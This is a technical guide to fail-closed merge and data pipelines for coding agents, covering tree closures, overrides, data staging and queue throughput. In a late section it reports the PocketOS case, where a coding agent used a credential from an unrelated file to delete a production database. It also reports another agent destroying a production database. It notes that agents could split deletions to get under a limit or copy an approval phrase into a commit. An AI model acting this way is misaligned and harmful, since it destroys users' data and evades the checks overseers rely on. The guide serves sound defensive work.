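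The tree's state also needs its own field, separate from the message explaining it. According to Skia's *Tree Sheriffs Documentation*, an older guide for a graphics library, people opened the tree by including the word "open" in a status message. An agent that writes "main should open at noon" could open such a tree by accident. An older version of Chromium's status-reading software is better designed because its default value is "unknown", which prevents a status that nobody has filled in from being read as open.

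### Mozilla's closure rules

Under Mozilla's guide, sheriffs close the trees for broken builds, mass test failures that could hide other failures, and infrastructure faults that affect many builds or tests. They also close the trees if they can't see what is happening, for example because the page that displays test results has stopped updating.

The rule on backlog is more specific. When there aren't enough machines for the waiting work, sheriffs regularly check whether builds start within 15 minutes and tests within 30, and close the trees if they don't. A backlog matters because changes keep landing while their tests wait. At 60 changes an hour, a 30-minute wait and a 10-minute test would let 40 more changes land on top of a fault before anyone saw it.

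For a fault in the code, sheriffs usually close only the affected tree, so developers can still use the *Try* service to test changes before landing them. For an infrastructure fault or an overload, they close Try as well.

Some of these rules look dated. The guide still mentions a branch called mozilla-inbound and tells sheriffs to announce closures on IRC, while Mozilla's current page, *Tree Closures and What They Mean for Developers*, directs readers to another chat service. The current page links to the old guide for how sheriffs decide, so the principles probably still hold. But its list of reasons for closures doesn't include the 15- and 30-minute limits or a backlog category.

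According to the current page, the most common reason for closing the tree is "waiting for coverage", and these closures usually last less than an hour. Nothing has failed, but too many tests on recent changes are still running, and sheriffs want the results before they allow more changes in. A pipeline that runs slow tests after merging can automate this kind of freeze by limiting how many commits may land without a result.

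### Automatic closers at Chromium and Fuchsia

A program can close a tree faster than a person can. The configuration of Chromium (2020), the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, lists the steps whose failure closes the tree, including fetching the source code, generating the build files and compiling. A failed test usually doesn't close the tree, although some *builders* (services that repeatedly build and test the code) can have a stricter rule that closes it if any step fails. The automatic closers act only on the main line of development.

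Each builder has its own closing rule, and Chromium's code keeps the tree closed while any rule reports a failure. A scheduled job updates the tree's state every minute and can also reopen it. In a Chromium code review, a developer explained that builders that don't test changes before a merge shouldn't close the tree. This seems fair to authors, who couldn't have foreseen the failure, but a fail-closed pipeline should add the missing test to its queue instead of ignoring the result.

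Fuchsia (2020), Google's operating system project, requires more evidence before its program closes the tree. Either one builder must fail several times in a row, or several must be failing at once. If a person has closed the tree, the program leaves it closed. After a person reopens the tree, the program can't close it again for two hours by default, so that it doesn't interfere with the people repairing the build. These rules are still in the code on Fuchsia's main branch.

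These rules suit people better than agents. The program closes the tree only between 9 am and 5 pm on weekdays, West Coast time, which leaves out 128 of the week's 168 hours. Agents work through the night, when a broken tree is most likely to go unnoticed. In the running example, 120 changes could also land during the two-hour wait. A better rule for agents would ignore only the failure the person dismissed, so a new failure could still close the tree.

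| | Mozilla | Chromium | Fuchsia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who closes the tree | Sheriffs | A program or a person | A program in working hours, or a person |
| Evidence needed | A sheriff's judgment | One failed build with a listed step | Repeated failures, or failures on several builders |
| Who reopens it | Sheriffs | The program, once every rule is clear | The program, or a person after a manual closure |
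| If the monitoring fails | Closed by default if the status service is down | Open in a 2020 outage | Open |

### When the closing system fails

In *PSA*, Rodley (July 2020) told Chromium's developers that their tree had been "very green lately" because the program that closed it automatically had been down. He announced a replacement, which he expected to make the tree more red.

Fuchsia's closer has the same weakness. It reads only completed builds, so a builder that stopped running after a success still looks healthy. Its older code also files a bug report before it closes the tree and doesn't handle errors from the bug tracker, so an outage there would probably leave a broken tree open.

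Mozilla chose the opposite default. A hook on its server refused every push if it couldn't reach the status service, according to the discussion of *Trees didn't auto-close when TreeStatus UI was not working*, a bug reported by aryx. In that incident the service still worked, but the web page that sheriffs used to close trees was down. The hook kept reading "open", and the sheriffs couldn't change it in their usual way. Maintainers therefore need a second way to freeze the tree, such as a command-line tool that doesn't depend on the web page.

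Closing trees by default can disrupt developers' work. In May 2024 Mozilla moved the status service into Lando, the system that lands its patches. In *deploys to LandoAPI close all trees for ~30m*, sheehan reported that the first software update after the move closed all trees for about 30 minutes. Developers couldn't use Try either.

The hook ran on Mercurial, a version control system similar to Git. Firefox switched to Git on April 30, 2025, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Git Migration Status* (2025), so the hook is weak evidence of how the current system behaves. A team that wants the same default should test its own setup.

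A pipeline can also close the tree by default when its monitoring fails, by treating "open" as a lease that expires unless renewed. The monitoring program checks that every validator has reported recently, then marks the tree open for the next five minutes. If the program crashes or a validator stops reporting, the mark expires and the tree closes. Updating the monitoring program then requires a short planned freeze or a second copy that takes over.

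### How often a freeze is a false alarm

Suppose validators run on main 400 times a day, and 0.5% of the runs fail although the code is correct. If a single failure is enough to freeze the tree, it will freeze needlessly twice a day. If main really breaks once a week, 14 of every 15 freezes are false alarms, and the people on call will soon learn to reopen the tree without checking why it froze.

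The pipeline can require a second failure on a rerun of the same commit before freezing the tree. If the errors are independent, the chance of two in a row is 0.005 × 0.005, or 1 in 40,000, which means one needless freeze in 100 days. But waiting for the rerun leaves the tree open for 10 more minutes, and if it is broken, ten more changes could land on it. A stricter pipeline can accept only repairs after the first failure and reopen automatically if the rerun passes. This adds two 10-minute pauses a day, about 1.4% of the time, but prevents those extra changes from landing on a broken tree.

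But random failures are often not independent. A full disk or an overloaded machine can make the rerun fail for the same reason as the first run. So can an outage at a server that supplies the project's dependencies, or a test that breaks only in the hour around midnight. What matters is r, the chance that the rerun fails after a false first failure:

needless freezes per day = 400 × 0.005 × r

With independent errors, r is 0.005. If a tenth of the false failures have a cause that outlasts the rerun, r is at least 0.1, and the tree freezes needlessly about once every five days, 20 times as often as with independent errors. Fuchsia's rule about several builders failing at once has the same weakness, because one network fault can make them all fail. Fuchsia's code therefore lets the team exclude failures whose summary matches a pattern, and one of its test cases excludes a failed download of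 the source code.

Running the second test on a different machine removes some of the shared causes. It is also worth rerunning the last commit that passed.

| Rerun of main | Rerun of the last good commit | Likely cause | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | A fault in main | Repairs only |
| Fails | Fails | A fault in the validator or its surroundings | Closed |
| Passes | Passes | A random failure, or an intermittent fault | Open, with the failure on record |
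| Passes | Fails | Unknown | Repairs only, with more reruns |

In the second row, main may be sound. Freezing it is still right because the pipeline can't check new changes either, but the validator needs fixing and nobody should revert code.

A team can measure its own false alarm rate before letting a program freeze the tree. Chromium's closer has a setting that makes it log what it would have done without closing the tree (Chromium, 2017). At two false alarms a day, two weeks of logs would contain about 28 cases to study.

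### Letting the repair in

If a freeze also blocks the repair, the tree has to be reopened before it can be fixed. In *Can't land on autoland when it's closed*, Akhgari describes a case at Mozilla. A sheriff asked him for a quick fix while the tree was closed and told him to put "CLOSED TREE" in the commit message, the usual way to bypass the block. Lando didn't support the phrase and rejected the fix. The sheriff eventually reopened the tree to let the fix in, which also opened it to everyone else's changes. About five years later, a comment on the same bug suggested that sheriffs fetch such fixes from the review system and land them by hand. Whether sheriffs should be able to use Lando on a closed tree remained undecided.

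The developers in that discussion also disagreed about how to repair a faulty change. Mozilla's written policy was to undo it at once, but sheriffs often gave its author a short time to fix it. Hengst, a sheriff, noted that a fix takes two pushes in total, while undoing and relanding the change takes three. Another developer pointed out that software can't enforce "a very short timeframe" and needs a number.

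In a pipeline with agents, reverting the change is the better default. A revert needs no new code, and if nothing else has landed since, it restores files that have already passed every test. Main can reopen while the agent repairs its change on its own branch. Chromium lets its *gardeners*, who do the same job as sheriffs, revert any change on suspicion alone. A program can approve a clean revert, while other repairs need another developer's approval. Gardeners can also disable tests, which agents shouldn't be allowed to do.

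Other rules can block a revert by accident. If a faulty commit added 20 files, undoing it deletes 20 files, and the server hook described earlier would reject the push for exceeding its deletion limit. Approving a repair should therefore lift that limit for the approved commit only.

### Repair and recovery

The repair should be a new commit on top of main. Moving main back with a force push would remove the fault, but it would also drop any good commits that landed afterwards, and agents that had already fetched the bad commit could push it again. The repair should start from a fresh, full clone, because a revert in a shallow clone emptied two branches in the Karakun incident.

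For a single bad commit, `git revert --no-commit` prepares the repair, and `git diff --cached --stat` lists what it would change. Someone has to read that list before the commit. If several commits are bad or nobody knows which one is, these commands create a commit with exactly the files of the last good version:

```bash
# GOOD: the last commit that passed. BROKEN: the commit main points to now.
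new=$(git commit-tree "$GOOD^{tree}" -p "$BROKEN" -m "Restore files from $GOOD") &&
git diff --quiet "$GOOD" "$new" &&
git push origin "$new:refs/heads/repair/512"
```

The history stays complete, and the good changes made after `GOOD` can land again later. The validator tests the repair branch, a maintainer approves its commit hash, and a push without force moves main to that commit.

If the queue merged the agent's commits without squashing them and they were then reverted, the agent has to revert the revert before it merges a fixed version of the same branch. Otherwise, Git treats the original commits as already present in main and brings in only the new fix.

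Commits can also disappear from main, usually through a force push. Any clone that had fetched them normally still lists them in its *reflog*, Git's record of where each pointer has been. `git reflog show origin/main` prints the earlier positions. Someone should immediately push the lost commit to a new branch on the remote, so that cleanup doesn't delete it, and then merge it into main. After 30 days, Git may by default remove reflog entries for commits that the branch no longer contains. A typical server keeps no reflog unless the team set `core.logAllRefUpdates` before the accident.

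The reflog can't restore uncommitted edits, and it doesn't help if the repository itself is lost. To recover a lost repository, the team needs backups stored where the agents' accounts can't write. A mirror that copies every update isn't enough, because it also copies deletions. `git bundle create` writes all branches and their history to one file, and the team can keep a dated file for each day.

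### What agents do during a freeze

Mozilla advises developers to use a tree closure to test their own changes, review other people's or work on another task. Agents can likewise keep working if they stop submitting to main, keep their commits on their branches and start new tasks from the last good commit. If overloaded test machines caused the freeze, agents should also stop running tests on their branches, because the repair needs those machines.

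One person or agent should hold the claim on the repair, and other agents should not join unless someone assigns them to it. Carlini's agents all fixed the same kernel bug and overwrote one another's work, and a broken main can cause the same problem. The lease service should also pause the expiry of claims on finished work that is waiting to merge, or other agents will take over those tasks and repeat them.

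The refusal message has to contain all this, since an agent knows only what it reads. emorley, in *Add closure message advice text to treestatus homepage*, suggested that sheriffs state the reason for a closure and the conditions for reopening, especially if they might leave before it ends. For agents the message might look like this:

```
FROZEN: main accepts repairs only.
Reason:    The build fails on every platform. See incident 512.
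Next:      Keep your work on your branch. Start new tasks from the last good
           commit, which the incident page lists.
Repair:    agent-04 holds the claim. Do not fix the build yourself.
Retries:   0. The queue keeps your change and its place in line.
Reopens:   When the full validator passes on main.
Ask:       The on-call maintainer.
```

If the system tells an agent that its change is queued, it must actually keep the change in the queue. In Chromium (2020), a change that is ready to merge waits while the tree is closed, so its author doesn't need to resubmit it. In *Autoland should retry pushes if a tree is closed*, dminor asked for similar behavior at Mozilla, where the system had marked such changes as failures. An agent that is told its change failed will probably start editing code that was fine.

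### Overrides that expire

People sometimes need to get past a freeze or a broken check, for instance when production and the validator are both down. If there is no official way to do so, they'll find their own, as the sheriff did by reopening the tree.

Some approval checks guard only against accidents. Mozilla's *Tree Rules* requires approval for direct pushes to firefox-main, but a developer can pass the check by adding a reason such as "a=backout" to the commit message. Mozilla introduced the check because people kept pushing to the wrong repository by mistake, and it is reasonable for that purpose. However, an agent that read the rule could add the same words to any commit.

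An override should come from a person's account that no agent can use. It should name one commit, the check it skips and the reason. It should expire after one use or 30 minutes, whichever comes first. If the server can't read the override or its expiry time, the normal rule applies. Chromium's merge service has an option that skips the tree check for a single change, which is much safer than opening the tree for everyone.

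The freeze shouldn't expire. If nobody has reopened the tree after an hour, the pipeline should alert another person, since the first person alerted may have gone home. Mozilla tells sheriffs to find a successor before their workday ends.

### Restarting the queue

When the tree reopens, test results from before the freeze no longer apply, because the repair has changed main. In the running example, an hour's freeze also leaves about 60 changes waiting. If they all enter at once and main breaks again, any of them could be the cause.

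The queue should first admit a single harmless change to confirm that the whole path works. It can then test batches of two and four before returning to eight, and it shouldn't go back to repairs unless main itself fails again. Agents should update their branches after a random delay, so that 20 of them don't fetch and test in the same second.

A limit on the merge rate can slow the restart further, but it must be higher than the rate at which new changes arrive. One project in Chromium's system allows one submission a minute. In the running example, new changes arrive at that same rate, so the backlog would never shrink under that limit.

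### Drills

A team can know that a pipeline fails closed only by breaking it on purpose. Mozilla did a simple version of this when it installed a new closure hook. Its plan was for a sheriff to close a tree and try to push to it, with the same test for a repository that required approval. Mozilla also wrote down how to restore the old hook if the new one failed.

Fuchsia tests its closer with 17 simulated cases, which cover nights, weekends and manual closures. The cases show that the program follows its rules, but the rules can fail open. One case confirms that the tree stays open when a builder has no results.

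A full drill uses a scratch branch with the same rules as main. The team first submits a harmless change with everything working and confirms that it lands. Otherwise a refusal later could have some unrelated cause. Then it switches off one validator, submits another harmless change, waits until every time limit has passed and confirms that the branch hasn't moved. It switches the validator back on, checks that changes land again and moves to the next one. The other parts of the freeze need drills too:

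| Drill | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Make a validator report success without running any tests | The change doesn't land |
| Cut the server off from the status service | The server refuses every push |
| Stop the program that monitors main | The tree closes within minutes |
| Block the web page for freezing the tree | A maintainer can still freeze it from the command line |
| Freeze the tree, then push an ordinary change and an approved repair | Only the repair lands |
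| Use an override one minute after it expires | The server refuses the push |
| Restore yesterday's backup to an empty server | Main points to the commit on record for that day |

The team should repeat the drills every month and after any change to the validators or the rules. It should check each result with a real push to the server, because the status page can be wrong. *treestatus UI sometimes shows old state after user changed state of tree*, a report by aryx at Mozilla, describes the page sometimes still showing "open" after a sheriff had closed the tree.

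## Applying the same controls to shared datasets

Agents also write to shared datasets, such as a customer table or a folder of training examples. They can damage data in the same ways they can damage code, and most of the same controls work, but a pipeline has to apply them differently.

A table can take up terabytes, so agents can't each have a full copy, and checking every row may take hours. Merging is also cruder. Git combines two edits to a text file line by line, but most large data files are in compressed formats that can't be merged this way. lakeFS, a version control system for data, merges whole files, so the merge fails if two agents correct different rows in the same file. If one agent deletes a file that the other hasn't touched, the deletion goes through without a conflict.

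Readers of a shared dataset also use new data immediately. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that should update three tables but fails after the first. Each table is valid by itself, but a dashboard that combines them mixes new figures with old ones and can't detect the mismatch.

Compilers don't catch errors in data. If an agent writes cents into a column that holds dollars, every value is still a valid number. Tests on a small sample give limited reassurance because a pipeline's behavior depends on the data as well as the code, so the same code can fail one day and succeed the next.

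### Write, audit, publish

Data engineers have a standard method for this, called *write, audit, publish*. An agent writes its changes to a staging branch that ordinary readers don't use. Validators then check the staged version. If they all pass, a single pointer update makes it the version everyone reads. If a validator fails or returns no result, the pointer stays where it is. Staging takes little extra storage, even for a huge table, because the new version reuses every data file that hasn't changed.

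### Apache Iceberg

Apache Iceberg is an open format for large tables. Every write creates a *snapshot*, which lists all the files that make up the table at that moment. Apache Iceberg's *Branching and Tagging* gives a procedure for staging a write:

1. The team sets the table's `write.wap.enabled` property to true.
2. It creates a branch from a snapshot of the table.
3. The agent sets `spark.wap.branch` to the name of that branch in Spark, a program for processing large datasets, and writes its data.
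4. A separate program validates the branch.
5. If the data passes, that program calls `fast_forward`, which moves main to the branch's latest snapshot.

Iceberg doesn't run the validators, so the publishing program has to handle timeouts itself by calling `fast_forward` only after every validator has reported a pass. It should also create a separate branch at the snapshot it wants to check, then validate and publish that branch. Otherwise the agent could write to its own branch after the audit, and the unchecked data would be published too.

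Iceberg doesn't force agents to stage their writes either. `spark.wap.branch` is a setting in the agent's session, and without it the write goes straight to main. Agents should therefore write through a service that always sets the branch.

A branch also doesn't protect a table's schema (its columns and their types), because all branches share one schema. If an agent drops a column while working on its branch, readers of main can lose it too. Schema changes therefore need a person's approval or a new table.

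When two writers commit at the same time, Iceberg uses a compare-and-swap to let only one succeed. Vanlightly explains in *Understanding Apache Iceberg's Consistency Model Part 1* that each writer supplies the location of the table's current metadata file and of its replacement, and the second commit fails. According to Apache Iceberg's *Reliability*, the writer whose commit failed then checks whether its assumptions still hold. A job that combines two small files into a larger one can try again if both files are still in the table. If someone has deleted one of them, the job has to fail because retrying would restore the deleted rows.

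Deletions need a stricter check. Suppose one agent deletes all orders marked "test" while another adds a new test order. Apache Iceberg's *Concurrent Writes*, part of its Go documentation, explains that by default the deletion fails if another writer has added matching rows in the meantime. A looser setting rejects the deletion only if another writer has deleted data from the same files.

Two staged branches can also conflict. If both start from snapshot 3 and the first is published, main is no longer an ancestor of the second, so main can't fast-forward to it. The agent has to repeat its write on the new main, and the validators have to run again. Apache Iceberg's *Spark Procedures* lists a shortcut, `publish_changes`, which applies certain staged writes to the table as it is now. The agent then doesn't have to repeat its write, but the published table is a combination that no validator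 has examined. A fail-closed pipeline should use `fast_forward` instead.

### lakeFS hooks

lakeFS keeps versions of whole collections of files in any format, and it can run checks itself. A *pre-merge* hook runs before a merge is final, and if it fails, lakeFS aborts the merge. The usual kind is a webhook, a request to the team's own validation server. According to lakeFS's *Webhooks*, the hook fails if the server returns an error or doesn't answer within a time limit, which is one minute by default. A timeout therefore blocks the merge.

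The hook's one-minute limit is too short to scan a large table, and raising it is a poor solution because lakeFS locks the branch while the hook runs. The pipeline can run the slow validators beforehand and store each result with the commit it applies to. The hook then only has to confirm that the exact commit passed and that main hasn't moved since.

Some hooks fail open, according to lakeFS:

- Hooks that start a job in Airflow, a scheduling program, can't block a merge on the job's result. lakeFS stops waiting as soon as Airflow accepts the job.
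- Hooks that run after a merge can't undo it.
- On a merge, lakeFS reads the hook definitions from the branch that the agent wants to merge. If the agent has deleted them, or the branch is older than the hook, the check doesn't run. The publishing program should compare the branch's definitions with those on main and refuse if they differ.

If two agents have changed the same file in different ways, the second merge into main fails. lakeFS's *Merge* describes an option that instead resolves conflicts by keeping one side's version. Agents shouldn't have access to this option. It applies to every conflict in the merge, so an agent that uses it to resolve a conflict in one file may overwrite a colleague's work in many others.

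Changes to different files merge without a conflict even if they are incompatible. Suppose one agent removes a customer from the customer file while another adds an order for that customer to the order file. Pre-merge hooks run on the source branch, so both changes can pass, and main ends up with an order for a customer who is no longer in the customer file. To catch this, the pipeline should merge main into the staging branch first and validate the combined result, as a merge queue does for code.

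### Several tables at once

Iceberg's pointer covers one table, so a pipeline that updates three tables has to move three pointers, and a reader may see some tables updated before others. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer on top of Iceberg that records the state of all tables in a single commit. Each pipeline run gets a temporary branch, and the platform merges it only if the whole run succeeds, so readers see either all of the run's updates or none of them.

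GitLake is part of a platform sold by Bauplan, where several of GitLake's designers work. Bauplan's customers create hundreds of thousands of branches a week, and Sheng and colleagues count about ten conflicts per 100,000 merge attempts. The rate is low because code generates the tables, so a conflict arises only when two writers change the code at the same time. Agents that edit rows directly would probably conflict more often.

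The team also searched a formal model of the system for inconsistent states and found one. In it, a run fails after updating one of three tables, and its branch stays open so that people can inspect it. Another agent starts a new branch from the failed one and later merges it into main, which publishes the half-finished update. Banning branches from failed runs would also prevent agents from resuming a run at the step that broke, so Sheng and colleagues leave the problem open. A pipeline could let agents build on a failed branch but refuse to publish the result until a complete run over all three tables has passed.

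### Validators and their limits

The limits below are illustrative and suit a table of 2 million customers. Each validator compares the staged version with the last published one.

| Validator | What it measures | Publish only if |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Names and types of columns | They match the agreed list |
| Row count | Change in the number of rows | It is between −2% and +5% |
| Missing values | Share of empty values (nulls) in each column | It has moved by at most 1 percentage point, up or down |
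| Duplicate keys | Rows that share a customer ID | There are none |
| Drift | Change in how values are distributed | The index is at most 0.1 |
| Deletions | Share of published customer IDs missing from the staged version | It is at most 1% |
| References | Orders whose customer doesn't exist | There are none |

A common measure of drift is the *population stability index*. The validator sorts the rows into categories and compares each category's old share p with its new share q:

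index = sum over all categories of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

The index is 0 if the shares haven't changed. Analysts often treat a value above 0.1 as worth investigating and one above 0.25 as a major shift. A significance test would be less useful here, because with millions of rows it also detects differences too small to matter.

Deletions need their own limit because the row count shows only the net change. If an agent deletes 12% of the customers and adds the same number of new rows, the count stays the same. This query for Spark measures deletions directly:

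```sql
-- Share of published customers that are missing from the staged version.
SELECT count_if(staged.customer_id IS NULL) / count(*) AS deleted
FROM shop.db.customers VERSION AS OF 'main' AS published
LEFT JOIN (
  SELECT DISTINCT customer_id
  FROM shop.db.customers VERSION AS OF 'candidate-812'
) AS staged
ON published.customer_id = staged.customer_id;
```

A staged table with no rows passes the checks for missing values and duplicates because it has neither. If the published table is empty, the query divides by zero, and some database systems then return null instead of an error. A comparison with null is never true, so the rule "refuse if the share is above 1%" would allow publication, while "publish only if the share is at most 1%" would prevent it.

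As with code, agents shouldn't control the validators. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025) describes a design for repairing failed pipelines in which an engineer writes the acceptance test and registers it with the platform. The platform runs the test on the agent's branch, and an engineer reviews the result before the merge.

### A clean-up that removes 12% of the rows

Suppose an agent has to remove duplicates from the table of 2 million customers. It treats rows with the same email address as the same person. But 236,001 customers signed up in a store and gave no email address. The agent's query groups all the rows with empty addresses, keeps one and deletes the other 236,000. It also removes 4,000 real duplicates. In total it deletes 240,000 rows, or 12% of the table, against a limit of 1%.

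| Validator | Published version | Staged version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | 14 columns | The same 14 columns | Pass |
| Row count | 2,000,000 | 1,760,000 | Fail |
| Missing email addresses | 11.8% | Almost 0% | Fail |
| Duplicate customer IDs | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Drift in where customers signed up | 15% in a store | 3.6% in a store, an index of 0.18 | Fail |
| Deletions | | 12% | Fail |
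| Orders without a customer | 0 | 310,000 | Fail |

Many teams check only whether missing values have increased. Such a check would pass this version, since nearly every remaining customer has an email address.

Main doesn't move, and the batch goes through the same quarantine procedure as a suspect batch of code, with some changes for data:

1. **Keep the evidence.** The publishing program puts a permanent tag on the staged snapshot and blocks writes to its branch. The audit branch in Iceberg's example expires after seven days, and routine cleanup could then delete the files that only this branch uses.
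2. **Record the deletions.** Besides the usual details, the record includes the query the agent ran and the 240,000 deleted IDs.
3. **Find the fault.** The pipeline doesn't need to bisect anything. It groups the deleted rows by their values and finds that 98% have no email address. A person looks at 20 of them and sees 20 different names.
4. **Release the good part.** The 4,000 real duplicates go into a new batch based on the current main. They make up 0.2% of the table, so the batch is within the limit. The other 236,000 deletions go back to the agent with the report.

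An agent that receives only the message "too many deletions" may split the job into smaller batches, which is a normal response to a size limit. Thirteen batches that each delete 1% of the remaining rows would remove 12% of the table without breaking the rule. Several agents could do the same by accident. If they made 60 such changes in an hour, the table would lose 45% of its rows. The validator should also compare each staged version with the one from 24 hours earlier and limit the total deletions.

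Sometimes a large deletion is intentional, such as when the company has sold part of its business. A person can then approve that one snapshot, as with a large revert in code.

### Freezing a dataset

Readers can continue during a freeze. Iceberg's readers use a fixed snapshot without taking a lock, so if the pipeline stops updating the main branch, they stay on the last good version, which gets older as the freeze continues. If a table normally updates every hour, a four-hour freeze may leave readers with data that is five hours old.

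A five-hour delay hardly matters for a monthly sales report, but a shop that relies on a five-hour-old stock list may sell things it doesn't have. The users of each dataset should agree on a maximum age for its data. They also need to see the time of the last update, because a dashboard with old figures looks just like one with new figures. Once the data passes the maximum age, any program that acts on it, for example by accepting bookings, should stop and alert a person.

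If a bad version has been published, the team has to move readers back to an earlier one. Apache Iceberg does this for a single table with `rollback_to_snapshot`, provided the earlier snapshot still exists. By default, its cleanup command removes snapshots more than five days old unless a branch or tag points to them, so the publishing program should tag each version that passes its checks. Rolling back doesn't recall emails sent or retrain models built using the bad version, so the team also needs a record of which programs read it.

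lakeFS can enforce a freeze with a hook. The sample configuration from lakeFS includes one called `no_freeze`, which sends a request to a server to find out whether production is frozen. If the server is down, the hook fails and the merge stops. As written, the sample also runs before every commit on every branch, so a freeze would prevent agents from committing work to their own staging branches. A team should limit that part to main.

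### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* quotes founder Jer Crane's account at length.

According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in *staging*, a test version of the software, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent deleted the volume, which held the production database, with a single request that took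 nine seconds. Railway didn't ask for confirmation.

Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they seemed to be gone too. Information Age reports that the newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old. Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

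Railway recovered the data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab said PocketOS was running again with all its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reproduces an April 27 post in which Crane confirmed the recovery. Railway also told Live Science that it had restored the data, for the article *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Some summaries leave out the recovery, including OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database that lists "significant data loss".

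The accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, because Railway's API deleted production data without a confirmation step and its backups were in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. But he conceded that the API deleted volumes immediately, while Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, and that the process for creating tokens didn't make their scope obvious. Critics on social media argued that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, and Crane replied that the agent had found the token by itself.

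The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its own safety rules. Its explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of its reasons. Whatever its reasons, the written rules didn't prevent the deletion.

Railway knew about the missing delay before the PocketOS case. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer reports deleting the wrong volume on April 13, and a Railway employee replies that the API's delete command is immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway added the 48-hour delay to its API. By May, customers could restore a volume deleted by mistake through an emailed link, according to a reply to shawn-gay (2026) in *Postgres DB Recovery*.

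A token limited to web domains would have stopped the agent, but a deletion limit in a validator would not have, because the agent deleted the storage underneath the database without writing to the database. Iceberg tables and lakeFS repositories have the same weakness, since all their branches and snapshots depend on the underlying storage. The storage needs its own delay before a deletion becomes final, and at least one backup should be inaccessible with any credential an agent might find. Railway's documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and recommends separate exports.

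A delay on deleting volumes doesn't protect against commands run inside the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted a group of tables asked Railway for a recovery like the one PocketOS got. The reply was that the PocketOS recovery worked because the agent had deleted a volume, which was a very different situation.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, July 2026), a Russian news report, describes another case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Some database tools now try to block destructive commands. According to Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, version 6.15 of its software refuses the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person consents. Prisma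 considers this insufficient. Agents that the software doesn't detect can still run those commands, and the check doesn't cover requests sent directly to a hosting provider, like the one at PocketOS.

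## What refusal costs in throughput

Every check in the pipeline delays some good changes. Before building anything, a team can estimate the delay from five numbers: the changes that arrive per hour, the validation time in hours, the number of runners, the runs per change and the share of time the tree is frozen.

capacity per hour = runners × (1 − share of time frozen) / (runs per change × validation time)

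Throughput is the capacity or the arrival rate, whichever is smaller. In the running example, 60 changes arrive each hour, 2% are faulty and a test run takes 10 minutes. Freezing the tree for 72 minutes a day blocks changes 5% of the time.

| Setup | Runs per change | Runners | Time frozen | Capacity per hour | What limits output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 1 | 1 | 0% | 6 | Testing in strict order |
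| Batches of eight | 0.29 | 2 | 0% | 41 | Runners |
| Batches of eight | 0.29 | 3 | 0% | 62 | Arrivals, barely |
| Batches of eight | 0.29 | 3 | 5% | 59 | Freezes |
| Batches of eight | 0.29 | 4 | 5% | 79 | Arrivals |
| Batches of eight, 20-minute tests | 0.29 | 4 | 5% | 39 | Validation time |
| Batches of four, 10% of changes faulty | 0.68 | 4 | 5% | 34 | Faults |

In the first row, extra runners would make no difference. The team would need eight runners to keep up in the last row, and its actual situation would be worse because a higher fault rate also leads to more freezes. *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* likewise lists the success rate of pull requests and the number tested at once as limits on existing merge queues.

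### Queues near capacity

A pipeline can be slow even when its capacity exceeds the average arrival rate, because changes come in bursts. In the simplest queueing model, with one server and random arrival and service times, the average number of changes waiting or under test is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the arrival rate divided by capacity. That is 4 changes at 80% of capacity, 9 at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. If one change arrives per minute on average, these numbers are also the average delay in minutes. A pipeline with several runners and batches would have different averages, but its delays would also rise steeply near full capacity.

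Spare capacity also determines how long the effects of a freeze last. Four runners can process 83 changes an hour, 23 more than arrive, so they clear the 60-change backlog from a one-hour freeze in 2.6 hours. Three runners can process only 62 an hour and need 29 hours, so they never catch up if the tree freezes for an hour every day.

### Cursor's case against strict gates

The best-documented argument for looser rules comes from Cursor's attempt to build a web browser with agents, the same project in which locks had slowed 20 agents to the pace of one to three. For a time, Lin required every commit to be fully correct. One small error, such as a typo or a changed interface, then halted the whole system. Many workers left their own tasks to fix the same error and got in one another's way.

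Lin also tried an integrator, a central role for checking quality and merging everyone's work. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so he removed it. Once he tolerated some errors, the system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. He reports that agents fixed errors quickly and that the error rate stayed small and constant. For releases, he suggests a separate "green" branch, with an agent that regularly takes a snapshot of the code and repairs the snapshot.

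This is the developer's own account of a research browser that Cursor never meant for outside use, and he gives no error counts. The peak is also a poor guide to the usual pace. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview with Lin, reports nearly 30,000 commits in total. That averages fewer than 180 an hour even if the agents made all of them during their one week of continuous running.

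On January 16, two days after Cursor announced the browser, an outside check, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026), reported that the browser failed to build, with 34 errors, and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. A week later, Willison published Lin's demonstration of a version that could display Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly.

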